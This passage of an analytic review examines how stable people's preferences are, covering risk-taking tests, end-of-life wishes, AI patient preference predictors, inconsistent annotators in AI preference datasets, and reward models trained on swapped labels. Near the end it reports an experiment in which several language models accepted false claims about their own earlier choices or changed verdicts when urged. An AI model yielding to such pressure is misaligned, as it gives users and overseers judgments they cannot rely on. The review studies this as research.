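If R is low, the adviser should ask more questions in the same sitting. If C is high, extra questions today won't help much in predicting what Ruth will want in ten years, so the adviser will have to ask her again, and S affects how soon. Half of the changeable part wears off in one year if S is 0.5, and in between six and seven years if S is 0.9.

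### What a retest correlation can't show

A task can have a low retest correlation even when people's preferences are stable. Suppose that everyone in a group averages between 28 and 32 pumps on a balloon-pumping task, and that each person's result varies by three or four pumps from day to day. The order of the group will be close to random on the second day, even though nobody's appetite for risk has changed. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may be so structured that individual differences have little effect on the results, and that the tasks need many trials to give a reliable score.

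The correlation also doesn't reflect any change that everyone shares. If a market crash lowers every customer's rating by 2 points, the correlation is 1, even though every portfolio may now be too risky for its owner. An adviser should therefore report the average change alongside the correlation.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the adviser measured the right thing. Smoking has the highest reliability in the meta-analysis, but the number of cigarettes someone smokes depends on addiction as well as appetite for risk. Risky driving also depends on having a car. On average, frequency measures had a correlation of only 0.02 with behavioural tasks, which mostly concern money. If an adviser asked Ruth how much she smokes, her answer would be very stable, but the adviser would learn almost nothing from it about her investments.

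Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.17, which fits the weak agreement between the six risk tasks described earlier. Random error partly explains the low figure, because two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. For a self-rating and a behavioural task, the highest correlation we could expect is √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. The actual average was 0.15, which suggests that the correlation would be about 0.38 without measurement error, so the two overlap but an adviser can't substitute one for the other.

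### Daily changes during the pandemic

Most panels in the meta-analysis repeat their questions after months or years, so they provide little evidence of day-to-day changes in preferences. Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, collected answers in the Netherlands every day for most of March and December 2020. Participants made 20 decisions about dividing an imaginary €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. The interest on the later payment and the chance of receiving it varied, which let the researchers estimate each person's risk aversion and patience together.

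Median risk aversion was almost the same in March (1.687) and December (1.688), but the people who answered on days when Dutch hospital admissions for COVID-19 rose faster were more risk averse and more patient. Median risk aversion was about 0.087 higher when the daily growth in admissions was 73 percentage points higher. A company comparing only the March and December figures would miss this variation.

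Most of the paper's data can't show whether preferences move daily within the same individuals, although the paper presents this result as evidence that they do. The 2,266 individuals it reports are 2,020 people in March and 246 of the same people again in December, which implies that nobody answered more than once in either period. The daily movement in March is therefore a comparison between different people who answered on different days. Only the 246 who returned can show whether anyone changed, and for them the link between admissions and risk aversion was of similar size but far from statistically significant (t = 0.92).

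Two other results are also reasons for caution. Answers to the study's simpler questions about risk and patience had no detectable relationship with admissions. Goossens and Knoef explain that simple questions are too coarse to detect small changes in preferences, which is plausible, but the same result would appear if preferences had not changed. Admissions in people's own province had no significant effect either, which the researchers attribute to the news reporting national figures.

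Even if the effect is real, it would change an adviser's recommendation only slightly. In the portfolio formula from earlier, raising risk aversion from 1.687 to 1.774 reduces the share in stocks from 91% to 87%, which moves about £2,200 of Ruth's £50,000 out of stocks. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of risk aversion in the Dutch sample was about twelve times as large as this daily effect. A better test would question the same few hundred people on many different days.

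Another Dutch study, *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth* (Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen, 2026), repeated an experiment in which people decided how to share risks to health and money between two strangers. The main group patterns largely reappeared, but the correlations between individuals' answers in the two rounds were only modest. A government choosing a policy for everyone could perhaps rely on the group averages, but a personalised system depends on the individual answers.

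### How often patients change their treatment choices

Hospitals encourage people to write advance directives, which record the treatments they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. This assumes their wishes will still apply when a doctor reads the document, perhaps years later.

Two reviews seem to disagree about how stable end-of-life preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies for which a stability rate could be calculated. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and found that in 10 of them, more than half of the patients changed their preferences.

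Much of the disagreement could come from how changes are counted. Murali and colleagues class a patient as unstable if she changes her answer at least once during a study, and some studies asked as many as seven times. If every patient gave her usual answer 90% of the time, like the imaginary person in the earlier table, 18% would be classed as unstable after being asked twice, 41% after five times and 52% after seven, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

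That is a rise of about 7 percentage points each additional time people were asked, which matches what Murali and colleagues found among the 15 better-quality studies. The match doesn't prove that the changes were noise, because real changes of mind would also add up the more often people were asked. But real changes should also increase with the length of the study, and Murali and colleagues found no sign of this. They rightly call these results exploratory, because there were only 15 studies. A hospital comparing its own figures with either review should first check how many times each study asked.

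Stability also depends on what people are asked. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% gave a stable rating of how important it was to extend their lives, compared with 86% for being comfortable. Comfort was an easy question, like the one-sided kidney cases, because most people rated it as important every time. People were divided on extending life, which is the preference that matters most when a doctor has to decide about resuscitation. Auriemma and colleagues also found that people kept to a refusal of treatment more often than to a request for it.

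### Illness and advance directives

Evidence is mixed on whether illness affects how stable preferences are. In Auriemma and colleagues' review, hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illnesses. Yet the nine studies that followed changes in people's health found no consistent link between those changes and changes in preferences.

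The later review found more specific effects, usually in one study each. Recently hospitalised cancer patients were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Patients who felt hopeless tended to shift towards preferring quality of life over length of life, and heart failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to shift towards wanting aggressive treatment. The last finding is a reason to check what a patient believes about her illness before recording a change in her preferences. If she asks for aggressive treatment because she wrongly thinks her condition is curable, correcting her may change her answer again.

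Advance directives don't seem to make preferences more stable. Auriemma and colleagues found greater stability among people who had done some advance care planning, but these people may already have had firmer views. Three randomised trials, which avoid this problem, found that planning had no significant effect on whether patients changed their preferences. In one observational study, patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, rather than rely on wishes recorded in advance.

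### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025).

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use large surveys to estimate the preferences of people similar to the patient in age, background and outlook. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal version, the P4. Developers would further train a language model on the patient's own records, emails and other writing.

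Related systems have so far been about as accurate as relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' partners. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports about 70% accuracy for GPT-4. In one of its experiments, accuracy rose from 53% when the model was given five of a person's earlier choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. An early prototype of the P4 agreed with its participants 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

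Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, list unstable preferences as an objection to these predictors, alongside bias, privacy and the loss of human judgement. Herington and Kluger also object that patients are often poor predictors of their own future preferences. A model trained on what a patient wrote has little chance of predicting what she would want if she couldn't have predicted it herself.

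Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that a P4 should be compared with relatives and old documents, since the objection, taken to its extreme, would invalidate advance directives too. The reviews support this reply. Stability was 70% or lower in 7 of Auriemma and colleagues' 24 studies, so a patient's own earlier answer may sometimes be no more accurate than a relative's guess. Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could learn from the patient's last few weeks or months, whereas a directive may be many years old.

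In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that training a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) destroys information needed to interpret a patient's messages. After training, the model has no record of when she wrote a message, to whom, or whether she was joking. Marchegiani would instead have software search the patient's writing and show her family the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. If she had written nothing relevant, the family would see that, whereas a P4 would still produce a plausible answer from patterns in other people's writing.

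Marchegiani's argument is stronger when a patient has changed her mind. If she wrote in 2015 that she would refuse a ventilator and in 2025 that she would accept one, the search shows both statements in order. A P4 might blend them, unless its developers kept the dates and gave recent text more weight. But the search can't help if the patient left no relevant statements, and some patients have no family to interpret the results. Earp and colleagues are right that even a rough prediction could be useful in such cases, as long as doctors know it comes mostly from other people's preferences.

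Earp and colleagues also suggest testing the model on people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. Researchers would predict these people's wishes from older data, then compare the predictions with what the people say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. The comparison should also include each person's own older answers. If a directive written two years earlier predicts a patient's current wishes as well as the model does, the model adds little for patients who have a directive.

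### What predicts stability in both fields

The evidence that **experience** makes preferences more stable is weaker than one might expect. Bagaïni and colleagues didn't include it among their predictors. The best evidence from medicine is that seriously ill people have more stable preferences than healthier people, but illness also changes what a patient is deciding about, so experience may not explain the difference. In one study from Murali and colleagues' review, patients with late-stage cancer changed their goals more often than those at an earlier stage, although nobody tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

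Self-ratings of risk preference are most stable in middle age and less stable in the young and the old, so an adviser with many customers in their twenties should expect a lower retest correlation than one whose customers are in their forties. The stability of smoking and drinking follows a similar pattern, but the stability of results on behavioural tasks shows no clear relationship with age. None of the nine studies of treatment preferences that examined age found that it affected stability, so a hospital has no good reason to assume that older patients' wishes are more settled.

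Domain, the part of life a question is about, explained 13.5% of the variation in retest correlations for risk, compared with 5.4% for age. Most of domain's effect came from frequency measures, where the correlations for smoking and ethics differ widely. The difference in stability between preferences about extending life and preferences about being comfortable suggests that the subject matters in medicine too. A single stability score for a whole questionnaire can therefore hide its least stable question.

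**The number of items** is the easiest of the four to change. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one. When they pooled all the measures, however, the number of items explained almost none of the variation in reliability, probably because behavioural tasks have many items and are still unreliable. By the standard formula, which assumes independent errors, averaging two comparable self-ratings raises reliability from 0.61 to 0.76, and averaging four raises it to 0.86. Someone would have to complete a typical behavioural task nearly five times to match the reliability of a single self-rating. The treatment reviews have no comparable figures because they count how many times researchers asked people about their preferences, not how many questions they asked each time.

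In the risk data, the survey panel explained 18.8% of the variation, more than any of these factors. Bagaïni and colleagues think this reflects unrecorded differences between panels, such as how carefully each one collected its data. Two companies could therefore ask similar customers the same question and get noticeably different retest correlations, so each needs to run its own retest.

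## Telling changed minds from noise, missing opinions and wording effects

A retest shows Ruth's adviser how often her answers change, but not why. She may have changed her mind, wavered over a close choice, reacted to the wording or never had an opinion. The adviser should update her profile after a real change, average out random error, rewrite a question that steers people towards one answer, and stop storing a preference where she has none.

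### A procedure for finding the cause

The adviser can narrow down the cause with five checks:

1. Repeat the identical question, with the same wording, options and layout.
2. Ask it again in different words that state the same facts.
3. Change the order of the options and of the surrounding questions.
4. Ask related questions whose answers should fit together.
5. Ask for reasons.

The adviser repeats the identical question first to get a baseline for the other checks. If customers contradict themselves 20% of the time on identical repeats and 35% of the time on reworded ones, the wording probably accounts for only 15 of those 35 points. The adviser asks for reasons last because explaining an answer can change it.

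| Pattern | Likely cause | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| She contradicts herself as often on identical questions as on reworded ones | Random error, or no opinion | Which of the two it is |
| She is steady on each wording but differs between them | A framing effect | Which answer she would stand by, and whether she read the two wordings as different facts |
| Her answer follows the order | A context effect, or a habit of picking the first option | Whether she has a preference underneath |
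| She is steady on each question, but her related answers conflict | She understands a term differently from the designer | Whether she is incoherent or the designer wrongly assumed that the questions were related |
| Her earlier answers agree with each other, and so do her later ones, in every wording | A preference change | What caused it, and whether the system should follow it |
| Her reasons fit her answer | She can defend it | Whether those reasons produced it |

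The first row is the hardest to resolve. If Ruth slightly prefers fund B and picks it 60% of the time, two of her answers will match 52% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin. Repeating the question will therefore hardly ever separate a weak preference from none. It works better to ask a related question with a wider gap between the options, such as a choice between 20% and 90% in shares. Someone with an attitude to risk should answer that consistently, while someone without one may keep wavering.

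Detecting a change of mind takes several answers before and after it. Suppose Ruth says yes three times and then no three times. A person who answers at random will switch exactly once in six answers about 16% of the time, so her answers aren't strong evidence of a change. If the adviser also asks the question six times in a second wording, random answers would switch exactly once in both series, at the same point and in the same direction, only about 0.2% of the time. Knowing that she lost her job at that point would help too. Sorting people by how stable their answers are, as in the four groups of the kidney study, doesn't identify the cause of any instability.

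Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. They calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Four categories of answer

The same paper sorts the answers that people give when judging AI systems into four categories and recommends a different treatment for each.

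| Category | Meaning | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement from whatever is salient | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misunderstood the task, misused the scale or didn't read | Fix the task or screen the people |
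| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Repeating a question doesn't show whether people understand it the same way. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could give perfectly consistent ratings while judging a different quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understood the question, or testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item. Similarly, Ruth's adviser could ask her whether "risk" means losing money for good or watching the balance go up and down.

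The categories help in deciding what to do, but assigning an answer to one of them is much harder. The paper's formal scheme classifies an annotator who repeats answers only about half the time as probably having non-attitudes, and this would include the person who picks fund B 60% of the time.

### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. One is PRISM, the source of the original ratings for PRISM-X (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom went on to talk with language models, holding 8,011 conversations across 21 models. They rated answers on a slider that showed no numbers. After the first turn, they rated two answers at a time, both from the model they had liked best.

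The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer each one helpfully. Everyone rated every request once.

Neither team had planned a retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find similar requests that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

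| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers from the AI. In the other 71, the person rated two different answers differently, as the researchers intended. The paper also reports a 54.9% rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs. Most of those pairs are probably different answers to a single prompt, because people seldom typed the same prompt twice.

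PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its creators had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, on the same topic but ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. The model may therefore have written two similar requests to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues don't say whether their seven pairs of requests came from the same starting points, but they judged that four of the seven differed in substance. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results in the headline figure (44%) came from people who sensibly rated the more harmful request in one of those four pairs more than 15 points higher.

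### Forty-four repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. This left 44 cases, with gaps that ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One person typed "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100, on three occasions according to the paper. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would put a routine greeting at both ends of the scale. They treated a neutral answer about Kanye West, rated 87 and 54, as a constructed preference because a person could see it as balanced or as evasive. Their examples of artefacts included an AI reply that only repeated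 the user's words. One person rated it 47 and then 1, probably because they had not read it properly the first time.

The 44 cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected only gaps of at least 15 points and don't report how many identical repeats had smaller ones. If they counted every pair of ratings, the single greeting supplied three of the 44. PRISM's creators had separately examined every case in which a person's prompt drew identical answers, and coincidentally also found 44. The median gap between ratings in that set was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. Most of those duplicates appeared on the screen together, so the gaps measure how precisely people use the slider rather than how their views change over time.

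Some of the contradictions that Ghafouri and colleagues found may also be between ratings given on a single screen. One person thanked an AI for investment advice and rated the identical reply both 100 and 50. After the first turn, PRISM normally displayed two answers from one model, and here they may have happened to match. That is a simpler explanation than the person typing the same thanks and receiving the same reply in two separate conversations, which is unlikely. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, a few people may not have moved it for the duplicate.

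The difference in the greeting's scores could also be a context effect. People rated opening answers next to those of other models, and those other answers may have changed between conversations. A person might rate a plain greeting 100 beside three error messages and 10 beside three warmer replies. The remedy would be to record what else was on the screen.

The researchers classified the cases by judgement and say that others might classify some differently. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers treat as support for their categories. But this pattern mostly follows from their method, because they used the type of content, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, to decide what counted as a non-attitude.

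### Different wordings of harmful requests

Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 70.8% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
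|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The app and reactor pairs have similar figures in the last column, but their averages suggest different causes. Increases and decreases in the app ratings cancelled out, which is what random error would produce. The average reactor rating fell by 15 points among 91 people, one of whom rated the first version 100 and the second 0. Random error should mostly cancel out in a group of that size, so the reactor pair is better evidence of a wording effect.

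Even so, the two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One was about raising reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the other was about getting the most power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request's purpose sounds almost ordinary, and a reader without an engineering background could reasonably find it less alarming. PluriHarms also lacks the first step of the diagnostic procedure. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so we can't tell how many of the gaps would have appeared with identical wording.

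In the four pairs that differed in substance, 7.9% of ratings reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. One person, for example, rated a mild description of cruelty to a cat 100 and a much more graphic one 6. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, but say they can't rule out confusion about the scale. Someone who briefly thought 100 meant "safe" would give the same ratings.

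### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Since nobody rated anything twice, the researchers needed a substitute for retest consistency. They grouped the requests into themes and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance of random sets of that person's ratings

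A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. They split people at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

A high ratio can also come from careful judgement. Suppose two people rate five requests about guns, ranging from how to buy one legally to how to smuggle them. The first person rates them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and the second rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If each person's ratings across the dataset have a variance of 900, their ratios are about 0.06 and 1.3. The second person looks inconsistent, although she has drawn the distinctions that PluriHarms was designed to capture. The first person looks both consistent and strict because he rates anything to do with guns as dangerous. This could explain much of the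 link between consistency and harsher ratings.

The 18.6% figure also doesn't match the appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the headline figure.

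Some flips were inevitable because the two halves differed by 13 points on average and PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline requests. Removing the most lenient half instead would be a useful comparison. If that flips the same prompts, the filter is mainly selecting strict people. The filtered labels also may not be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering on these measures improves a reward model.

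### Whether better noise models are enough

A critic could accept that people are inconsistent and still see no need for the four categories, since statisticians already have models in which some people are noisier than others and some items are harder. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the categories call for different treatments, and that inconsistency leans towards lenient ratings instead of scattering evenly. The second half of the reply depends on the inconsistency ratio, so it is weak. The first half is better, as a small extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows:

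P(A over B) = σ(c × (V_A − V_B) + d × w)

Here c measures how consistently a person follows the difference in value, w is +1 for one wording and −1 for the other, and d is the strength of the wording effect. Suppose one customer has no opinion and picks A half the time under either wording. Another has d = 2.2 and values the options equally, so she picks A 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other. If the company uses the wordings equally often and doesn't record which one it used, both customers pick A 50% of the time and no noise model can distinguish them. If it records the wording, the model can easily distinguish them.

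The critic is right that the mathematics can handle these effects, but it needs information that the usual data lack, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. Training methods that correct for noise need the same information. No version of the model can show whether to act on the 90% or the 10%.

Averaging many ratings removes only errors that point in different directions, so it can't remove a wording effect like the one in Ruth's answers about the fund. The second objection, that errors average out when a company collects enough ratings, is reasonable for a general chatbot whose developers use many different prompts and wordings. But averaging does little for a personalised system, because it can't combine Ruth's answers with other people's without losing what makes her different.

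Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. But they give no separate figures for people who passed, and inattention also varies with content, since people are more likely to skim a greeting than an answer about abortion. The researchers could recognise carelessness when someone rated an obvious failure highly, but they would have counted a careless rating of a good greeting as a non-attitude. The distinction between carelessness and having no opinion may not matter much for training a model, since both kinds of answer deserve little weight, but it matters to a company deciding whether to pay people more for careful work or stop asking the question.

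### Whether people can say which answer was real

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the adviser can resolve Ruth's conflicting answers by asking her which one she meant. It tested choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced the option they chose. In the original version, psychologists swapped photographs of faces, and people did not notice at the time in 87% of cases.

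Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, Wu showed the chosen answer by itself on a new page and asked why the person had preferred it. In four trials per person, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labelled it as the person's choice. People objected in 18 of these 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

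In one trial, a participant picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Such cases were not the most common kind, however. Wu used language models to classify the reasons people gave and checked the results by hand:

| Reason given after a swap | Trials |
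|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 (9%) |
| Fitted the answer on the page, which the person had rejected | 42 (21%) |
| Fitted the answer the person had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 (35.5%) |

People defended the wrong answer in about a fifth of the trials. They more often gave reasons that matched their original choice, which suggests they still had some memory of it. The 91% also includes people who noticed but said nothing. Nine people who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed the website was faulty, or not wanted to cause trouble.

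These results show that a fluent reason is poor evidence that a person chose an option, or chose it for that reason. They don't show that the original choice was random, since a person can prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget its details within seconds of clicking on it. Wu didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would have repeated their choices. A researcher could test this by showing the pairs again a week later and checking whether people were less consistent on the ones where they had missed a swap.

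The 91% also doesn't measure how many training labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software records the click before anyone asks for a reason and doesn't swap the answers. The choices were probably close, though, since Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. People seem to notice more swaps when they have a stake in the matter. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants detected between a third and a half of the swaps as they happened.

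Wu cites other research in which swapping people's choices influenced what they chose later, and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote. An adviser should therefore be careful about telling Ruth what she prefers. If a database error leads it to say "You told us you were comfortable with high risk", she may agree, explain why and become more comfortable with risk. It's safer to show her both of her recorded answers, with their dates and wording, and ask her to choose again.

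Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem, because models that change their verdicts easily are a poor check on whether a person's verdict was stable. Wu told 15 models, most of them now at least a year old, that they had picked an answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning, which they had been able to reread, four accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time.

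### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much unreliable labels harm reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the results. The models were then tested on comparisons with their original labels. The table shows results for the smaller of two models, whose accuracy was about 67% with no labels swapped.

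| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

As the proportion of wrong labels rose, accuracy (the share of pairs in which the model scores the winner higher) barely changed at first. The reward signal, which is the average gap between the winner's and loser's scores, shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

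The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this difference. If people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, the gap between their scores should be 2.2. Swapping 30% of the labels reduces the recorded share to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, which reduces the gap to 0.66. The preferred answer still scores higher, so an accuracy test counts the pair as correct. In practice, a smaller gap also makes it easier for other influences, such as answer length, to change the ranking.

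Small falls in accuracy are more serious than they look, because guessing would score 50%. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Wu also used the models to pick the best of 64 answers and judged the picks with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped, and disappeared at 50%. The models trained on swapped labels still gave their picks higher scores when they had more answers to choose from, but this would happen with any scorer, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first. A developer should therefore track the score gap as well as accuracy, and test the model's picks on people who didn't supply the training data.

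The swaps in this experiment were artificial, and real errors may do more or less damage. Wu found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. We'd expect people to be least reliable on close calls, so their errors could be especially damaging. But Wu reversed every label in the small-gap group, whereas an annotator who tossed a coin on each of those pairs would reverse only about half.

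## How accurate a personalised model can be when people disagree with themselves

Even a perfect model of someone's preferences would mispredict some of their answers, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach given this inconsistency. Without an estimate of it, a company can't tell whether a model that correctly predicts 70% of its customers' answers is mediocre or close to the best possible.

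### The ceiling for ratings

Suppose a person's rating is a true value t plus an independent random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If a model predicts f, its expected squared error is

(f − t)² + s²

A better model can reduce its own error but not the random error in a person's ratings, so its root-mean-square error can't fall below s, the standard deviation of that random error. When a person rates the same thing twice, both ratings contain random error, and the root-mean-square difference between them is s × √2. Researchers can therefore estimate s by having people rate things twice and dividing that difference by √2.

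In a 2009 experiment with films, the root-mean-square difference between people's repeated ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.816, which implies that s was about 0.39 to 0.58. The Netflix Prize ended the same year with a winning error of about 0.857. That error should be compared with s, which was at most 0.58, and not with 0.816, which would make it look almost unbeatable. If Netflix's customers were as inconsistent as the people in the experiment, random error accounted for only 21% to 45% of the winners' squared error.

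The estimate also depends on how long people wait before rating again. In 2011, 306 users of Moviepilot, a commercial film site, gave 6,299 second ratings to films they had already rated there. Some of the first ratings may have been old. If a viewer's taste had changed since then, the change would be counted as noise, and a model that tracked it could be more accurate than the estimated limit. A very short gap causes the opposite error because of the memory effects described earlier.

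Luck affects the ceiling too. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35% of them always gave a trailer the same rating, while about half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. The researchers then derived how much a perfect model's error would vary from one set of ratings to the next. If everyone is equally noisy, their formula reduces to a standard deviation of

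s / √(2N)

where N is the number of ratings in the test. With s = 0.5, this is 0.035 for 100 ratings and 0.0035 for 10,000. When Jasberg and Sizov scored three recommenders on successive rounds of ratings, the ranking changed between rounds. One of the three was perfect by design, yet it came second in one of the rankings. A company comparing two good models on a small test should therefore expect the order to change sometimes. For the 2.8 million ratings in the Netflix test set, this kind of luck hardly matters.

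A model can still learn what people want when their answers are noisy. By the earlier estimate, the random error in one of Ruth's risk ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If a model predicts customers' ratings with an error of 1.5 points, its typical distance from their true values is only √(1.5² − 1.2²) = 0.9 points. Testing the model against the average of four ratings per customer would measure this distance more directly, because averaging halves the random error.

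The largest recommenders now predict clicks and purchases, so they rely less on star ratings. Predictions of clicks and purchases also have a noise ceiling, but it is hard to measure because a person rarely sees the same page twice in the same circumstances.

### The ceiling for choices

When there are only a few possible answers, a model does best by always predicting the one a person gives most often. If Ruth picks A 80% of the time, a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. As we saw with repeated questions, two of her own answers agree only 68% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by her consistency gives 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18, so the model predicts Ruth's answers better than her own earlier answer does, because its prediction doesn't contain the random error in that earlier answer.

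| How often she picks A | Accuracy of always predicting A | Agreement between two of her answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 1.15 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 1.21 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 1.18 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Retest consistency therefore puts limits on a model's maximum accuracy but doesn't equal it. If p is the chance that a person gives their most common answer, two of their answers agree between p² and p of the time. When a group's answers agree at a rate of A, the maximum accuracy is between A and √A. If A is 68%, the maximum is between 68% and 82%. It is at the bottom of this range if each person is either perfectly steady or answers at random, as Converse believed. The calculation assumes that nobody remembers their first answer or changes their mind.

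The ceiling also depends on what information the model has about the question. In the earlier example, Ruth accepts a fund 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. If the company uses both equally often and doesn't record which she saw, the model does best by always predicting "yes", which is right 60% of the time. If the company does record the wording, the model can predict "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, which is right 80% of the time.

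### Language models that imitate individuals

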